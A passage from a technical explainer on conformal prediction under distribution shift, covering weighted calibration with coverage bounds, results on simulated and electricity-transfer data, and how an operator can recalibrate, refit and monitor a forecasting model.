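The method works better with a score whose distribution is stable over time. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of stock prices and found that coverage stayed near 90% when they divided the error by the predicted volatility, but varied much more when they did not. The NLL has a similar weakness because of its log σ̂ term, so the scaled residual or the HPD value is a better choice for data with calm and volatile periods.

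### Giving recent cases more weight

The user can also weight calibration cases by age. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, choose a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each case before seeing the data, and give the new case weight 1 at infinity. Let d_i be the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all n+1 scores and their distribution after case i and the new case swap places. Then

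coverage ≥ 1−α − Σ_i w_i d_i / (1 + Σ_i w_i)

If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the weights do not lower the guaranteed coverage. For independent cases, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Users cannot compute d_i from the data without further assumptions, so the bound is useful only if they have reason to believe that the heavily weighted cases resemble the new one.

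A common choice is to multiply the weight by a constant ρ for each step into the past. If the cases are independent and their distribution changes by at most ε per step, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1−ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is two percentage points. If the distribution instead changed abruptly once, k steps ago, coverage falls by at most ρ^k. With the same ρ, this bound is about 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

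A smaller ρ discounts old data faster but reduces the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.9, the weights of past cases always add up to less than 9, so a 90% prediction set is always the whole outcome space. With ρ = 0.99 and a long history, the effective sample size is about 200.

Barber and colleagues compared three versions of full conformal prediction with linear regression and a 90% target. The first used no weights, the second weighted the scores with ρ = 0.99, and the third also used these weights to fit the regression. They tested all three on simulated data in which the coefficients changed abruptly or gradually, and on electricity transfers between two Australian states.

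| Data | No weights: coverage, width | Weighted scores: coverage, width | Weighted scores and fit: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
| Gradual drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |
| Electricity transfers | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |

Weighting the scores restored most of the lost coverage but made the intervals wider, because the regression still relied on old data. Weighting the fit as well made the intervals narrower than the original ones. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the electricity data to make them exchangeable, all three versions had coverage of 90% to 91%, which confirms that the order of the data caused the shortfall.

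### Recalibrating and refitting

Recalibration computes a new threshold from recent cases and keeps the density model. This is enough when the model still ranks outcomes well and only the overall size of its errors has changed. In the example with growing noise, recalibration widens the set to 2.47 GW on either side of the mean. This is the shortest interval with 90% coverage, so refitting the model would not improve it.

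Refitting is better when the errors have a pattern the model could learn. Suppose the standard deviation stays at 1 GW but demand now averages 2 GW above the forecast. Recalibrating the old model restores coverage with an interval 6.6 GW long, while refitting allows the same coverage with an interval of 3.3 GW. After refitting, the operator has to calibrate again on recent cases that were not used to fit the new model. If there are too few recent cases for both, recalibrating the old model first restores coverage sooner.

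The simplest warning sign is a rising miss rate. Ten or more misses in 50 days are rare at 90% coverage, but they occur about 90% of the time at the 73% coverage in the example. An operator who repeats this check every day will eventually get a false alarm, so continuous monitoring calls for a sequential test of exchangeability. Barber and colleagues mention such tests as a separate line of work.

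The scores can reveal a change before many misses accumulate. The operator can record the rank of each new score among the calibration scores. These ranks should be spread evenly, and a concentration at the high end means that outcomes have become more surprising to the model. For a normal density, the two parts of the NLL help to identify the cause:

- If (y−μ̂)²/σ̂² averages well above one, the model understates the noise or has the wrong mean. In the example with growing noise, the average rises from 1 to 2.25.
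- If the signed errors y−μ̂ are mostly positive or mostly negative, the mean is wrong and the model needs refitting.
- If log σ̂ rises while the scaled errors stay the same, the inputs have moved towards cases that are harder to predict. The model may still be right, and a weighted threshold or a more even score may be enough.

The operator can monitor log σ̂ and the share of empty sets without waiting for outcomes. This is useful when outcomes arrive late, because the operator cannot compute the miss rate or update α_t until they do.
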